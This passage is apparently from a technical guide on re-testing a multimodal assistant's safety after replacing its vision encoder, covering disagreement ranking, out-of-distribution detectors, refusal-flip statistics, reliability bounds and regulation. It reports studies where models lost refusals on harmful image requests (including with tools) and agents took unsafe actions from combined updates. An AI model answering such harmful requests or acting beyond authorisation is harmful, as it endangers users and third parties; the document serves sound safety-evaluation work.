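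The added images also have to vary in ways that affect safety. For example, two chat screenshots can look almost identical but differ in one word that makes the request dangerous. If every screenshot in the alignment set shows a weather app, the map may learn the features screenshots share without learning to preserve the features that distinguish words.

None of the studies cited here measured how far images from a safety test differ from those in a typical alignment set, or whether the two encoders disagree more on them. Indirect evidence suggests that they do. In LLaVA, FARE-4 lowered the score on reading text by 26% but on general questions by only 8%. The control encoder that Yousaf and colleagues trained to preserve CLIP's behaviour on safe images also changed how LLaVA described unsafe ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) links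 the consistency of similarity scores across datasets to the models' training objective, so a score from photographs may predict similarity on other kinds of images better for some pairs of encoders than for others.

### Ranking images by disagreement

While both encoders are available, the developer can look for these failures directly by running both on the same large and varied collection of images, calculating a matching error for each image, and inspecting the images with the largest errors. This requires no labels and no replies from the language model, so it can cover far more images than a refusal test.

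For each patch p of an image x, the error is

e(x, p) = ‖s(g′(x))ₚ − g(x)ₚ‖² / V,

where s is the stitching layer and V is the average squared distance of the old patch vectors from their mean. A drop-in swap has no stitching layer, so s leaves the features unchanged. The developer should record the largest patch error as well as the average. Suppose a handwritten note covers 4 of a picture's 576 patches, and the errors are 1 on those patches and 0.05 elsewhere. The average is 0.057, which looks normal, even though the map has lost the note.

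Suppose the company runs both encoders on 20,000 images, of which 3% are screenshots, and finds that 120 of the 200 images with the largest errors are screenshots. That is 60%, or 20 times their share of the whole collection. The company could then add screenshots to the alignment set, refit the map and measure the error on other screenshots. It should also include its 1,500 test requests in the ranking, since a large error on one is a reason to doubt that the old reply still applies.

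A developer can also compare the encoders without fitting a map. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, introduced a score called PNKA that compares an image's relations to all the other images in a set. For image i, let k(i) be the list of dot products between its old features and those of every image in the set, after subtracting the average features. Let k′(i) be the same list for the new encoder. The score is

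PNKA(i) = cos(k(i), k′(i)).

The score is 1 when the two lists are proportional. Like CKA, it doesn't change when the features are rotated or uniformly rescaled, so a high score doesn't mean that the old connector can use the new features.

Kolling and colleagues applied this score to pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Earlier work had found CKA values above 0.9 for such pairs, and most images did score high. But on average, 710 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks' predictions differed most on these low-scoring images, and the networks misclassified most of them. When Kolling and colleagues altered a tenth of the test images, those images scored lower than the rest.

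### How well disagreement predicts errors

A ranking is less useful if the top-ranked images aren't the ones on which behaviour changes. Ma, Han and colleagues came close to testing this with larger encoders in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026). For each image, they listed the 50 most similar ImageNet training pictures according to each of three encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labels. They measured disagreement by how little CLIP's list overlapped with the other two.

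They then compared this disagreement with the errors of classifiers trained on CLIP's features. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 across nine datasets and was only 0.09 on EuroSAT. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.18 means that for two images picked at random, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures measure a single system's errors rather than how behaviour changes after a swap, but they suggest that disagreement between encoders only weakly predicts which answers will be wrong.

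*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports a more troubling result from adversarially trained networks. By three measures of overall similarity, two networks' features were more similar on images where their predictions differed than on images where their predictions matched. Only a nearest-neighbour measure showed lower similarity on the images with different predictions, and the difference was moderate.

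This seems to conflict with Kolling and colleagues' finding that predictions differed most on images with low similarity. The networks differed in their training, and a score for a whole group of images can hide variation within it. Neither experiment involved a language model. A developer can reasonably use large errors to find types of image that need more testing. They should also run a random sample of low-error images through the whole system, because similar features don't guarantee the same reply.

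### Distance from the alignment set

The company can compute matching errors only while it can run both encoders. After it retires the old one, it can still use an out-of-distribution detector to measure how unusual each new image's features are relative to those from the alignment set. Three common types of detector measure this differently.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest images in the alignment set. It's simple, but it can miss an unusual value in a single direction. Suppose an image is 10 away from its nearest neighbour, and changing u from 0 to 1 adds a difference of 1 in a new direction. The distance becomes √(100 + 1), or about 10.05, so the score hardly changes even though the map's error rises to 2.97.

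The Mahalanobis distance avoids this by dividing each direction by how much it normally varies. Its square is

d(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average of the alignment set's features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each direction varies and how the directions vary together. In the ridge example, a value of 1 is 100 standard deviations from the average, so it would dominate the score. In practice Σ is hard to estimate along directions that barely vary, and developers often add a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.01, the same value still contributes a distance of about 10.

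Energy-based detectors use the scores that a classifier gives to its possible classes. If the scores are a₁, …, aₖ, the energy is

−log(exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₖ)).

The layer detectors in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* flag an input when its energy, which is calculated from its class scores, is above a threshold. An image that clearly belongs to one of three classes might have scores of 8, 0 and 0 and an energy of about −8, while an unfamiliar image with scores of 1, 1 and 1 has an energy of about −2.1. Each detector was first trained to classify a layer's normal features, then trained further on features from a collection of unrelated pictures. To do the same, a company would need labels for some of its alignment images, and the detector might fail to flag a type of image missing from the unrelated collection.

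The developer sets the threshold on held-out images from the same source as the alignment set. If the threshold flags 1% of those images, an assistant that handles a million ordinary images a day will produce about 10,000 flags. None of the studies cited here compared the three methods on an encoder swap, so the developer should test them on images whose matching errors it already knows.

Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict from CLIP's features alone how much the three encoders' lists of neighbours would overlap. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and measured overlap was 0.737. To monitor inputs after the swap, a company could also train a similar network on the new encoder's features before retiring the old one, then flag images on which the two encoders would probably have disagreed. However, the correlation fell to 0.405 on EuroSAT and 0.394 on ImageNet pictures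 with heavy noise, so the predictions were least reliable on unfamiliar images, which most need checking.

### What these checks miss

Two encoders can agree because neither captures the features the task depends on. On PCAM, where the task is to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, the original CLIP scored 52.0% and both FARE encoders scored 50.0%. The two possible answers are equally common, so a classifier can score exactly 50% by giving the same answer for every picture. If both FARE encoders did this with the same answer, they agreed on every picture and were wrong on half of them.

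A low matching error is evidence that the new system will behave like the old one, whether or not the old behaviour was safe. That is what the company wants to know about images from the original safety evaluation, because it already has the old system's replies to them. If nobody tested an image, a low error only means that the new system will probably respond as the old one would have, and that response is unknown. For example, if neither encoder can read a faint handwritten note asking for help with a poison, the matching error will be small, but nobody has tested how the assistant responds to such a note.

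If only the new encoder can read small print, a map from new features to old ones can still fit perfectly, so ranking images by that map's error won't flag a page of small print. For swap 3, the developer should also fit a map from old features to new ones and rank images by its error, following Almudévar and Ortega's advice to stitch in both directions.

Detectors for unusual images have a different weakness, because an unusual image isn't always one on which the encoders disagree. FARE-2 classified drawings as accurately as CLIP did, so a detector that flagged every drawing would mostly raise false alarms. Missing an image on which the encoders do disagree is more dangerous for a company that has already retired the old encoder. If the new encoder gives a photograph of a real gun the same features as a photograph of a toy, and toys are common in the alignment set, a detector that reads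 only those features won't flag the gun.

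## How much to test again after the swap

Matching errors and detectors can show where a new encoder is likely to go wrong, but the company has to send image requests to the new system and judge the replies to find out whether it still refuses. The number of requests it needs depends mostly on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. But even a very large set can reveal little about the encoder if the requests are badly chosen.

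### Requests that depend on the picture

If a request's wording reveals the harm, the language model can refuse it without using the picture, so the request barely tests the encoder. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such requests are in four existing test sets. A safety classifier judged each item twice, once with its picture and once from the text alone.

| Test set | Judged harmful with the picture (%) | Judged harmful both with the picture and from text alone (%) |
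|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 |
| JailbreakV | 65.36 | 65.00 |
| HarmBench, image version | 30.91 | 30.00 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 |

In every set, fewer than 1% of the items needed the picture to count as harmful. A classifier that was bad at interpreting pictures would give the same result, so a second experiment is more convincing. Hu and colleagues used only text to train LLaVA-1.5 7B to refuse harmful requests. Its rate of safe replies rose from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench and from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe.

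VLSBench then introduces a test set of the same name, with 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless by itself. One pair combines a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about how much to use for fast results. On this set, LLaVA gave safe replies 6.6% of the time before training, 14.0% after text training, and 35.5% after the most effective training on image-text pairs. The gap between the two kinds of training was smaller for a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which reached 67.4% with text training and 78.4% with image-text training. So refusals learned from text can carry over to pictures, but how far depends on the model.

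The company needs both types of request. Even a harmless picture can weaken refusals of harmful text, as it did in LLaVA, so requests with harmful text can show whether the new image vectors disturb refusals. Checking whether the new encoder still recognizes a syringe requires requests that depend on what the picture shows. The company should report results for the two types separately.

The company can find which refusals depend on the picture by sending its existing requests to the old system again with a blank image. Suppose the old assistant refused 470 of the 500 borderline requests with their real pictures, and still refuses 380 of those 470 with a blank one. Then 90 refusals depended on what the picture showed. If the new encoder missed the hazard in half of these, the overall refusal rate would fall by 9 points, but the rate on the 90 would fall by 50 points. Since a blank image can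 itself change refusals, the company should also try the text alone.

If 90 is too few, the company can write new requests around the types of image on which the two encoders differ most, and a random sample of other types. Ordinary image filters won't help find these types. Two widely used detectors of explicit images flagged none of the pictures in VLSBench, because the harm comes from combining the picture with the question.

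### Missing the hazard or answering anyway

A system that stops refusing a request may have failed to recognize the hazard, or may have recognized it and helped anyway. Yu, Bae and Moon separate these cases in *Revisiting VLLM Safety Evaluation*. In one example, a picture of a hooded figure is meant to suggest computer hacking, and the question asks what equipment is needed to achieve the person's look. The model harmlessly suggested a dark cloak and a mask, but a judge following the usual instructions labelled the reply unsafe.

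Yu and colleagues tested six models on 448 pairs from VLSBench and picked out the harmless replies that had missed the hazard. A judge given the usual instructions labelled between 83% and 94% of these unsafe, depending on the model. With this judge, a new encoder that recognized fewer hazards would raise the unsafe rate even if none of the replies helped anyone do harm. A judge told to flag only harmful content would count the same replies as safe, and the company would not notice that its assistant no longer recognized the hazard. The assistant might then give a harmful answer to a different question about the same picture.

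Another experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests a way to tell the two failures apart. They gave Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 500 harmful requests with pictures, and it refused 76.2% of them. It refused 85.6% when they added a caption describing the hazard, but only 61.6% when they added an accurate caption that left the hazard out.

For each lost refusal, the company could ask the new system to describe the picture, then repeat the request with a caption that names the hazard, such as a weapon. If the description leaves out the weapon and the caption restores the refusal, the encoder or connector probably lost that information. If the system describes the weapon correctly and still helps, better image features are unlikely to fix the problem. The caption test isn't conclusive by itself, because the caption states the harm in text, and many models refuse harmful text more readily than harmful pictures.

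### Counting the flips

Suppose the new system refuses 455 of the 500 borderline requests, 15 fewer than before. The company can learn more by comparing the old and new replies to each request than by comparing the totals alone.

| | New system refuses | New system answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system refused | 445 | 25 |
| Old system answered | 10 | 20 |

The system lost 25 refusals and gained 10. McNemar's test uses only these 35 flips. If the swap had no tendency in either direction, each flip would be like a coin toss, with a loss as likely as a gain. For b losses and c gains, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the exact two-sided p-value as

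P = min{1, 2 Pr[Binom(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c)]}.

The chance of 10 or fewer heads in 35 tosses is about 0.0083, and doubling it gives a P of about 0.017. A standard test that compared only the totals, 470 and 455, would give about 0.07 and might lead the company to dismiss the change as chance. If the company only wants to detect a loss of refusals, it can use the one-sided version, which omits the doubling. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends that version for detecting damage to a model's accuracy.

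McNemar's test can miss lost refusals, though, if the model gains as many new ones. With 25 refusals lost and 25 gained, P would be 1, but the model would now answer 25 requests it used to refuse. The company therefore has to check how many responses changed as well as whether the gains and losses balance, and read each answer that replaced a refusal.

Many flips can occur in both directions. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares refusals with and without access to tools, for seven models on three test sets of harmful requests with images. With tools, the models lost more refusals than they gained in all 21 comparisons. On VLSBench, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 171 refusals and gained 60. Kimi-K2.5 lost 236 and gained 192, a net loss of only 44 despite 428 flips. The study added tools rather than replacing the encoder, and some of the flips may be ordinary variation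 between runs.

To measure that variation, the company should run the old system twice on the same requests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* points out that flips often occur even when the model hasn't changed. If two runs of the old system disagree on 12 of the 500 requests, then 50 flips after the swap are far more than randomness would explain, while 15 might not be. The same judge should also score the old and new replies, or some flips will come from differences between judges.

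If the company tests 20 categories of harm separately at a 5% threshold, it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Holm's adjustment reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This stricter test may miss a real problem in a small category, which is another reason to read the lost refusals themselves.

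### Showing that the new system is not much worse

A high p-value isn't evidence that the two systems are equally safe. If the company tested 50 requests and found that the new system had stopped refusing three and started refusing one, the p-value would be 0.63, but a test that small could miss a serious decline.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new system is worse than the old one by at least a set margin, which is the largest loss the company is willing to accept. The company approves the swap only if the results are strong enough to reject this assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes such a test for two models evaluated on the same data. The company must set the margin before it looks at the results, or it could choose one that the new system happens to pass.

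Suppose the margin Δ is 2 percentage points and the old refusal rate is 94%. The company accepts a 5% risk of approving a system that is worse by the full margin, and wants an 80% chance of approving one that is just as good as the old one. If it sends different requests to each system, it needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 1,740

requests per system. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

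If it sends the same requests to both systems, the uncertainty depends on the share f that flip, and the formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / Δ².

If 7% of requests flip, as in the table of 35 flips, the test needs about 1,080 requests. If only 2% flip, about 310 are enough. Halving the margin from 2 points to 1 would quadruple the number of requests needed in each case.

The existing 500 borderline requests are therefore too few. With 500 requests and 7% flips, a new system just as good as the old one would pass only about half the time. With 25 losses and 10 gains, the estimated decline is 3 points and could plausibly be as large as 4.9, so the new system fails the test. The company would need 580 more requests to reach 1,080, and it has to collect the old system's replies to them before it retires the old encoder.

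These formulas treat the requests as independent. If the company writes five versions of each request and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, it needs three times as many items, because five near-copies provide much less information than five separate requests.

### Failures that should never happen

A margin of 2 points is too loose for the 1,000 severe-harm requests, where the old assistant failed none and a single new failure is unacceptable. McNemar's test is also unsuitable, because even five lost refusals with none gained would give a two-sided p-value of 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

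If the new system also fails none, the company can calculate how high the system's true failure rate could still be. A system with failure rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n.

| Failure-free tests | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% |
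| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

At a failure rate of 0.3%, an assistant that received 10,000 severe-harm requests a month would answer about 30 of them. So even a perfect result on the full set does not rule out failures that the company would consider serious.

Testing a random 300 of the 1,000 requests would save time, but it could miss failures that the company could find by running the full set. If the new system fails five of the 1,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 17% chance of missing all five. It makes more sense to rerun every request that the old system passed.

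The limits also assume that each test is a random draw from the requests the assistant will receive. Testers usually write severe-harm requests themselves, so the result applies to requests like theirs and may not hold for a type that nobody thought of. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a conservative way to relax the independence assumption, but no formula can correct for a type of image missing from the tests.

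The assistant's replies also vary randomly between runs. If it wrongly answers a request on one run in 20, a single test has a 5% chance of catching the failure, and ten runs have about a 40% chance. Repeated runs therefore help find unstable refusals, but ten runs of 100 requests don't count as 1,000 independent tests in the table.

### Partial credit for old results

Running 3,000 new severe-harm tests is expensive, and ignoring the 1,000 old ones that the assistant passed seems wasteful. With conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, evaluators can give the old results partial weight.

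Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Assessors can rarely justify a whole prior, so in the conservative version they make only a few statements they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those statements, and report the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives. Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

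In the simplest case, the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most p, and is already confident to degree θ that it is at most some smaller number ε. The worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, it takes about 1,730 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence.

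To use tests of an old system as well, the assessor adds a second belief, held with confidence φ, that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a self-driving vehicle that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. They use the same values of θ, ε and p and set φ to 0.9, partly because difficult driving conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raised the reported confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones.

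The exact figures are doubtful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof, and Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, had already published a formula for the same beliefs. With m old tests and n new ones, none of which failed, it gives the odds that the new failure rate is at most p as

(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ / [(1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + (φ − θ)(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ].

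For the vehicle, these odds give a confidence of 0.847 instead of 0.899, and the 1,000 winter scenarios count for as much as about 160 summer ones. In both calculations, old tests count for much less than new ones. If the company could defend the same beliefs about its assistant, its 1,000 old severe-harm tests would reduce the 1,730 new tests by less than a tenth.

### When nobody can defend the assumption

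The vehicle itself didn't change between winter and summer, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. An encoder swap is such a change. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) deals with this case, using the expected failure rate instead of a confidence level.

Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and knows nothing about the new system except that it is no worse with confidence φ. Before any new tests, the highest expected failure rate consistent with these beliefs is

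1 − (φ − 0.01)(1 − 0.001),

as long as φ is above 0.01. The formula allows for the possibility that the new system fails every time unless both beliefs are true. The table gives this worst case for several values of φ. The row for 0.5 applies the formulas from Littlewood and colleagues to a value they didn't tabulate.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Worst case with no new tests | Worst case after 1,000 failure-free new tests |
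|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 51.0% | 0.13% |
| 0.01 or less | 100% | 100% |

With no new tests, even a confidence of 0.9 allows an expected failure rate of 11%, over a hundred times the limit claimed for the old system. After 1,000 new tests, it hardly matters whether the confidence was 0.5 or 1. The last row shows 100% because the calculation then starts with no usable belief about the new system. The simple limit of about 0.3% after 1,000 tests doesn't depend on that belief, so it would still apply.

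The credit for old tests is just as fragile in the formula from Salako and colleagues. If the other values in the vehicle example stay the same, 1,000 old tests are worth about 530 new ones when φ is 0.95 and about 160 when φ is 0.9. At 0.87 they are worth nothing, and the assessor would get higher confidence by ignoring them. Once φ falls below θ, the result no longer depends on φ.

More old tests don't solve this problem. In the same example, the credit for old tests peaks at the equivalent of about 260 new tests, when there are around 2,200 old ones, and then declines. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain why. The assessor allows for the possibility that the old system was nearly perfect and the new one is bad, and a long record without failures makes that possibility more likely relative to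 the others.

The decline disappears under the stronger assumption that, whatever the old system's failure rate was, the new system is no worse with confidence φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, so the new system can fail only where the old one would also have failed. An extra image filter that can only block requests nearly meets this condition, but a new encoder doesn't because it can miss a weapon that the old encoder recognized.

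Better benchmark scores aren't enough to defend a φ of 0.9 either. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a component that is more reliable by its own specification can still make the whole system less reliable if the specification misdescribes what the system needs from it. A record of past swaps would be better evidence. If none of 29 comparable swaps had raised the failure rate, the company could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such swaps are harmless. But none of the encoder-swap studies described earlier reports results from a full safety suite both before and after the change.

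The company should therefore run all 1,000 requests again and not count its old severe-harm results as statistical evidence about the new system. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 similarly accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider that rule arguably too harsh, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. But nobody has yet measured how often replacing an encoder does so. The company should still keep the old replies, because without them it can't tell which requests the new system no longer refuses.

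## Deciding which results to keep and recording the change

After rerunning the 1,000 severe-harm requests, the company still has to decide what to do with every other result in its evaluation record. It also has to write those decisions down so that someone can check them after the next change.

### A decision table

The table below is one reading of the experiments and arguments described so far, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. "Stands" means the company can keep the old result without retesting that behaviour. "Targeted check" means the company repeats the parts of the test whose results are most likely to have changed, and keeps the rest if the repeated results still hold. "Redo" means the old result no longer counts as evidence about the new system, although the company still needs the old replies to count flips.

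| Old result | 1. Drop-in | 2. Stitched | 3. New connector | 4. New connector and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only results | Stands: text never reaches the encoder | Stands, same reason | Stands, same reason | Redo refusals and certificates; targeted check of capability |
| Capability score on images | Targeted check: losses can be confined to some types of image | Redo: the map may fail on images unlike the alignment set | Redo: the new connector has learned different features | Redo: both parts have changed |
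| Refusal rate on images | Redo: similar ordinary scores can hide changed safety behaviour | Redo, same reason | Redo: connector training may not have included refusals | Redo: training can weaken refusals |
| Robustness to altered images | Redo with new attacks; targeted check of compression and cropping | Redo with new attacks | Redo with new attacks | Redo with new attacks |
| Formal certificate for images | Redo, unless a proven bound on the feature change fits within the old margin | Same, with the stitching layer included in the bound | Same, with the bound on the connector's output | Redo: the old proof covers a different language model |

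Text-only results remain valid only if the rest of the configuration is unchanged. A few dozen text requests are enough to catch an accidental change, such as an edited system prompt. After swap 4, the company can't rely on ordinary text tests to detect lost refusals, since those tests missed the damage in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

After a drop-in swap, the targeted capability check should cover the images users send and the image types with the largest matching errors. A check on familiar photographs alone would have missed FARE-2's losses on satellite pictures. With a foreign encoder, rerunning all the capability tests is simpler, since software can score most of them against an answer key.

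I would make an exception to the verdict on refusals for a very small update. If the new encoder's features for each of the 1,500 test pictures differ from the old encoder's by no more than the old encoder's own features differ between two kinds of chip, a targeted check is enough, because rerunning every request would mostly measure random variation. I wouldn't extend this exception to an update whose differences are small only on average.

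The company's plan needs a separate entry for image filters. If a filter uses the encoder's features, the company must measure the filter's miss rate again after any of the four swaps. The company can keep the old miss rate for a filter that has its own unchanged encoder.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Regulators consider whether a changed product needs formal approval again, which isn't quite the same as whether an old test result is still informative. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest testing requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. A general photo assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a version that helps a hospital triage patients could be.

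The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which *Article 3* of the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. These include accuracy and robustness. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that under Article 3(23) a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

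An encoder swap usually leaves the system's purpose unchanged, so whether the rule applies depends on how the swap affects compliance. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of software architecture as an example. The definition itself is slightly stricter because it requires that compliance actually be affected, and a recital can guide the reading of an article but not override it. An unplanned foreign encoder would be hard to treat as routine under either wording. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the old encoder doesn't clearly trigger the rule, but the provider would still have to test it to show that compliance was unaffected.

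CERRE discusses a close parallel, in which the vendor of a hiring system replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version. It treats the case as open and says the answer depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. CERRE's reading has no legal force. Its project also had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how regulators treat updates. The EU's AI Office was still preparing its own guidelines in June 2026.

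A provider can plan for an encoder swap. Article 43(4) specifically exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined and documented those changes beforehand. An encoder replaced by engineers is not a change the system learned by itself, so the provider would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition instead. A useful plan would name the kind of encoder, the tests it must pass and the limits on any loss. A statement such as "We may update the vision model" would be too vague to assess.

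Even in a full new assessment, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, for this. For a high-risk system, this would support keeping the text-only results after swaps 1, 2 and 3, as long as the file explains why the swap doesn't affect them.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Act applies to most systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. An encoder swap in 2028 could therefore bring an older hiring system under the Act for the first time. A customer that substantially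 modified a vendor's high-risk system would become its legal provider and take on a provider's duties.

### Three other sets of rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. A provider that signs it can do a reduced assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full risk assessment. The new model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause large-scale harm, finds no meaningful rise in its scores on relevant capability benchmarks, and knows of no difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. Replacing the encoder wouldn't clearly require a full assessment under these conditions, but it could if the new encoder made the model noticeably better at, say, interpreting photographs of laboratory work. The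 conditions concern harms on the scale of biological weapons, so meeting them wouldn't show that the assistant still refuses the company's 500 borderline requests.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Periodic fine-tuning of an existing encoder suits these plans well, because the manufacturer can state the test sets and minimum scores years ahead. A different encoder that didn't exist when the manufacturer wrote the plan doesn't fit. The manufacturer would then have to apply the FDA's ordinary test for whether a change needs a new application, which is whether it could significantly affect the device's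 safety or effectiveness. A new encoder in a device that reads scans would probably meet that test.

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It is built around a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. When something changes, the developer does an impact analysis to find which claims and evidence are affected. A new vision encoder would trigger that analysis, since claims about detecting pedestrians depend directly on the encoder. How much the developer must retest depends on the findings.

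### Proposals for robots and self-improving systems

Robotics researchers have proposed similar procedures in more detail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that should trigger an impact analysis, including model fine-tuning or replacement, recalibrated sensors, new firmware and new users. A minor change may need only regression tests of the parts it affects, while a change to "core behavior" or to the hazards the robot meets may require a renewed evaluation of the whole system. The list covers any encoder swap, but the proposal doesn't define "core behavior", so two engineers could classify the same swap differently. The proposal does rule out releasing an update solely because its average benchmark score is better.

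*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that a new encoder can cause. It can invalidate the mapping between states that one method relies on to preserve safety conditions when transferring a safe policy to a new environment. It can also change the features that failure detectors read. Zhou and colleagues therefore want evidence from the updated system before recalibrating a detector, and warn that raising its alarm threshold just to reduce interruptions can conceal declining safety. The company would face the same temptation if its image filter began raising false alarms after the swap.

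They also argue that approval for physical operation needs evidence on the complete combination of components. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) add that the running system must match the version that reviewers accepted, including parts other than the weights, such as stored skills. The company would therefore need to run the final tests on a frozen copy with the production filter, prompt, preprocessing and numeric precision, because a test of the new encoder in a research notebook would cover a different configuration.

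All three works are surveys that collect findings and recommend procedures. None tested its procedure on an encoder swap, so there are no measurements of how many failures it would catch or how much testing it would avoid. Zhou and colleagues propose future research on selective reassessment, in which a developer reuses the evidence that is still valid and tests only the claims in doubt.

### Updates that are safe separately and unsafe together

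Companies often change several parts in one release, and approving each part separately can miss failures that arise from the combination. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates surgical risk and two others use its score. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan. One of the other systems then gets worse at detecting deteriorating patients, although nobody changed it, because its inputs have moved outside the range on which it was validated. A vision encoder similarly supplies inputs to the connector, the language model and sometimes a filter.

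In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured how often such failures occur in agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They kept the language model fixed and updated the software around it: its memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their example, members of an authorized group may use the accounts in the agent's memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

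For each pair of updates, they ran the same request in four configurations: with neither update, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three configurations and could still do the task with either update alone. They counted a joint failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates and its tool calls or other actions showed that the behaviour came from the combination. They tested sets of three updates in the same way, with eight configurations each. A set of three was eligible only if the agent was also safe with every pair from the set.

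| Test | Combinations tried | Eligible | Joint failures | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, pairs | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, pairs | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2 |
| Agent Security Bench, pairs | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5 |
| AgentDojo, sets of three | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.9 |
| Agent Security Bench, sets of three | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.5 |

The rates don't transfer to other systems. All 600 AgentDojo pairs came from 60 versions of one banking request, combined with one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update, so many of the 22 failures may share a cause. The 18.2% rate comes from 11 eligible pairs. The study used one language model, Qwen3-32B, and no images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how common these failures are in deployed systems. They do show that joint failures occur without an attacker, and that testing every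 pair can still miss a failure that occurs only when three updates are combined.

Testing the complete system helps only if the tests trigger the interaction. On AgentDojo, 6 of the 157 eligible pairs still failed under a method that re-evaluates the whole agent after each update. Checking every action before the agent carried it out reduced the failures to one, but added about 104 seconds per task.

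### Testing a new encoder with a new filter
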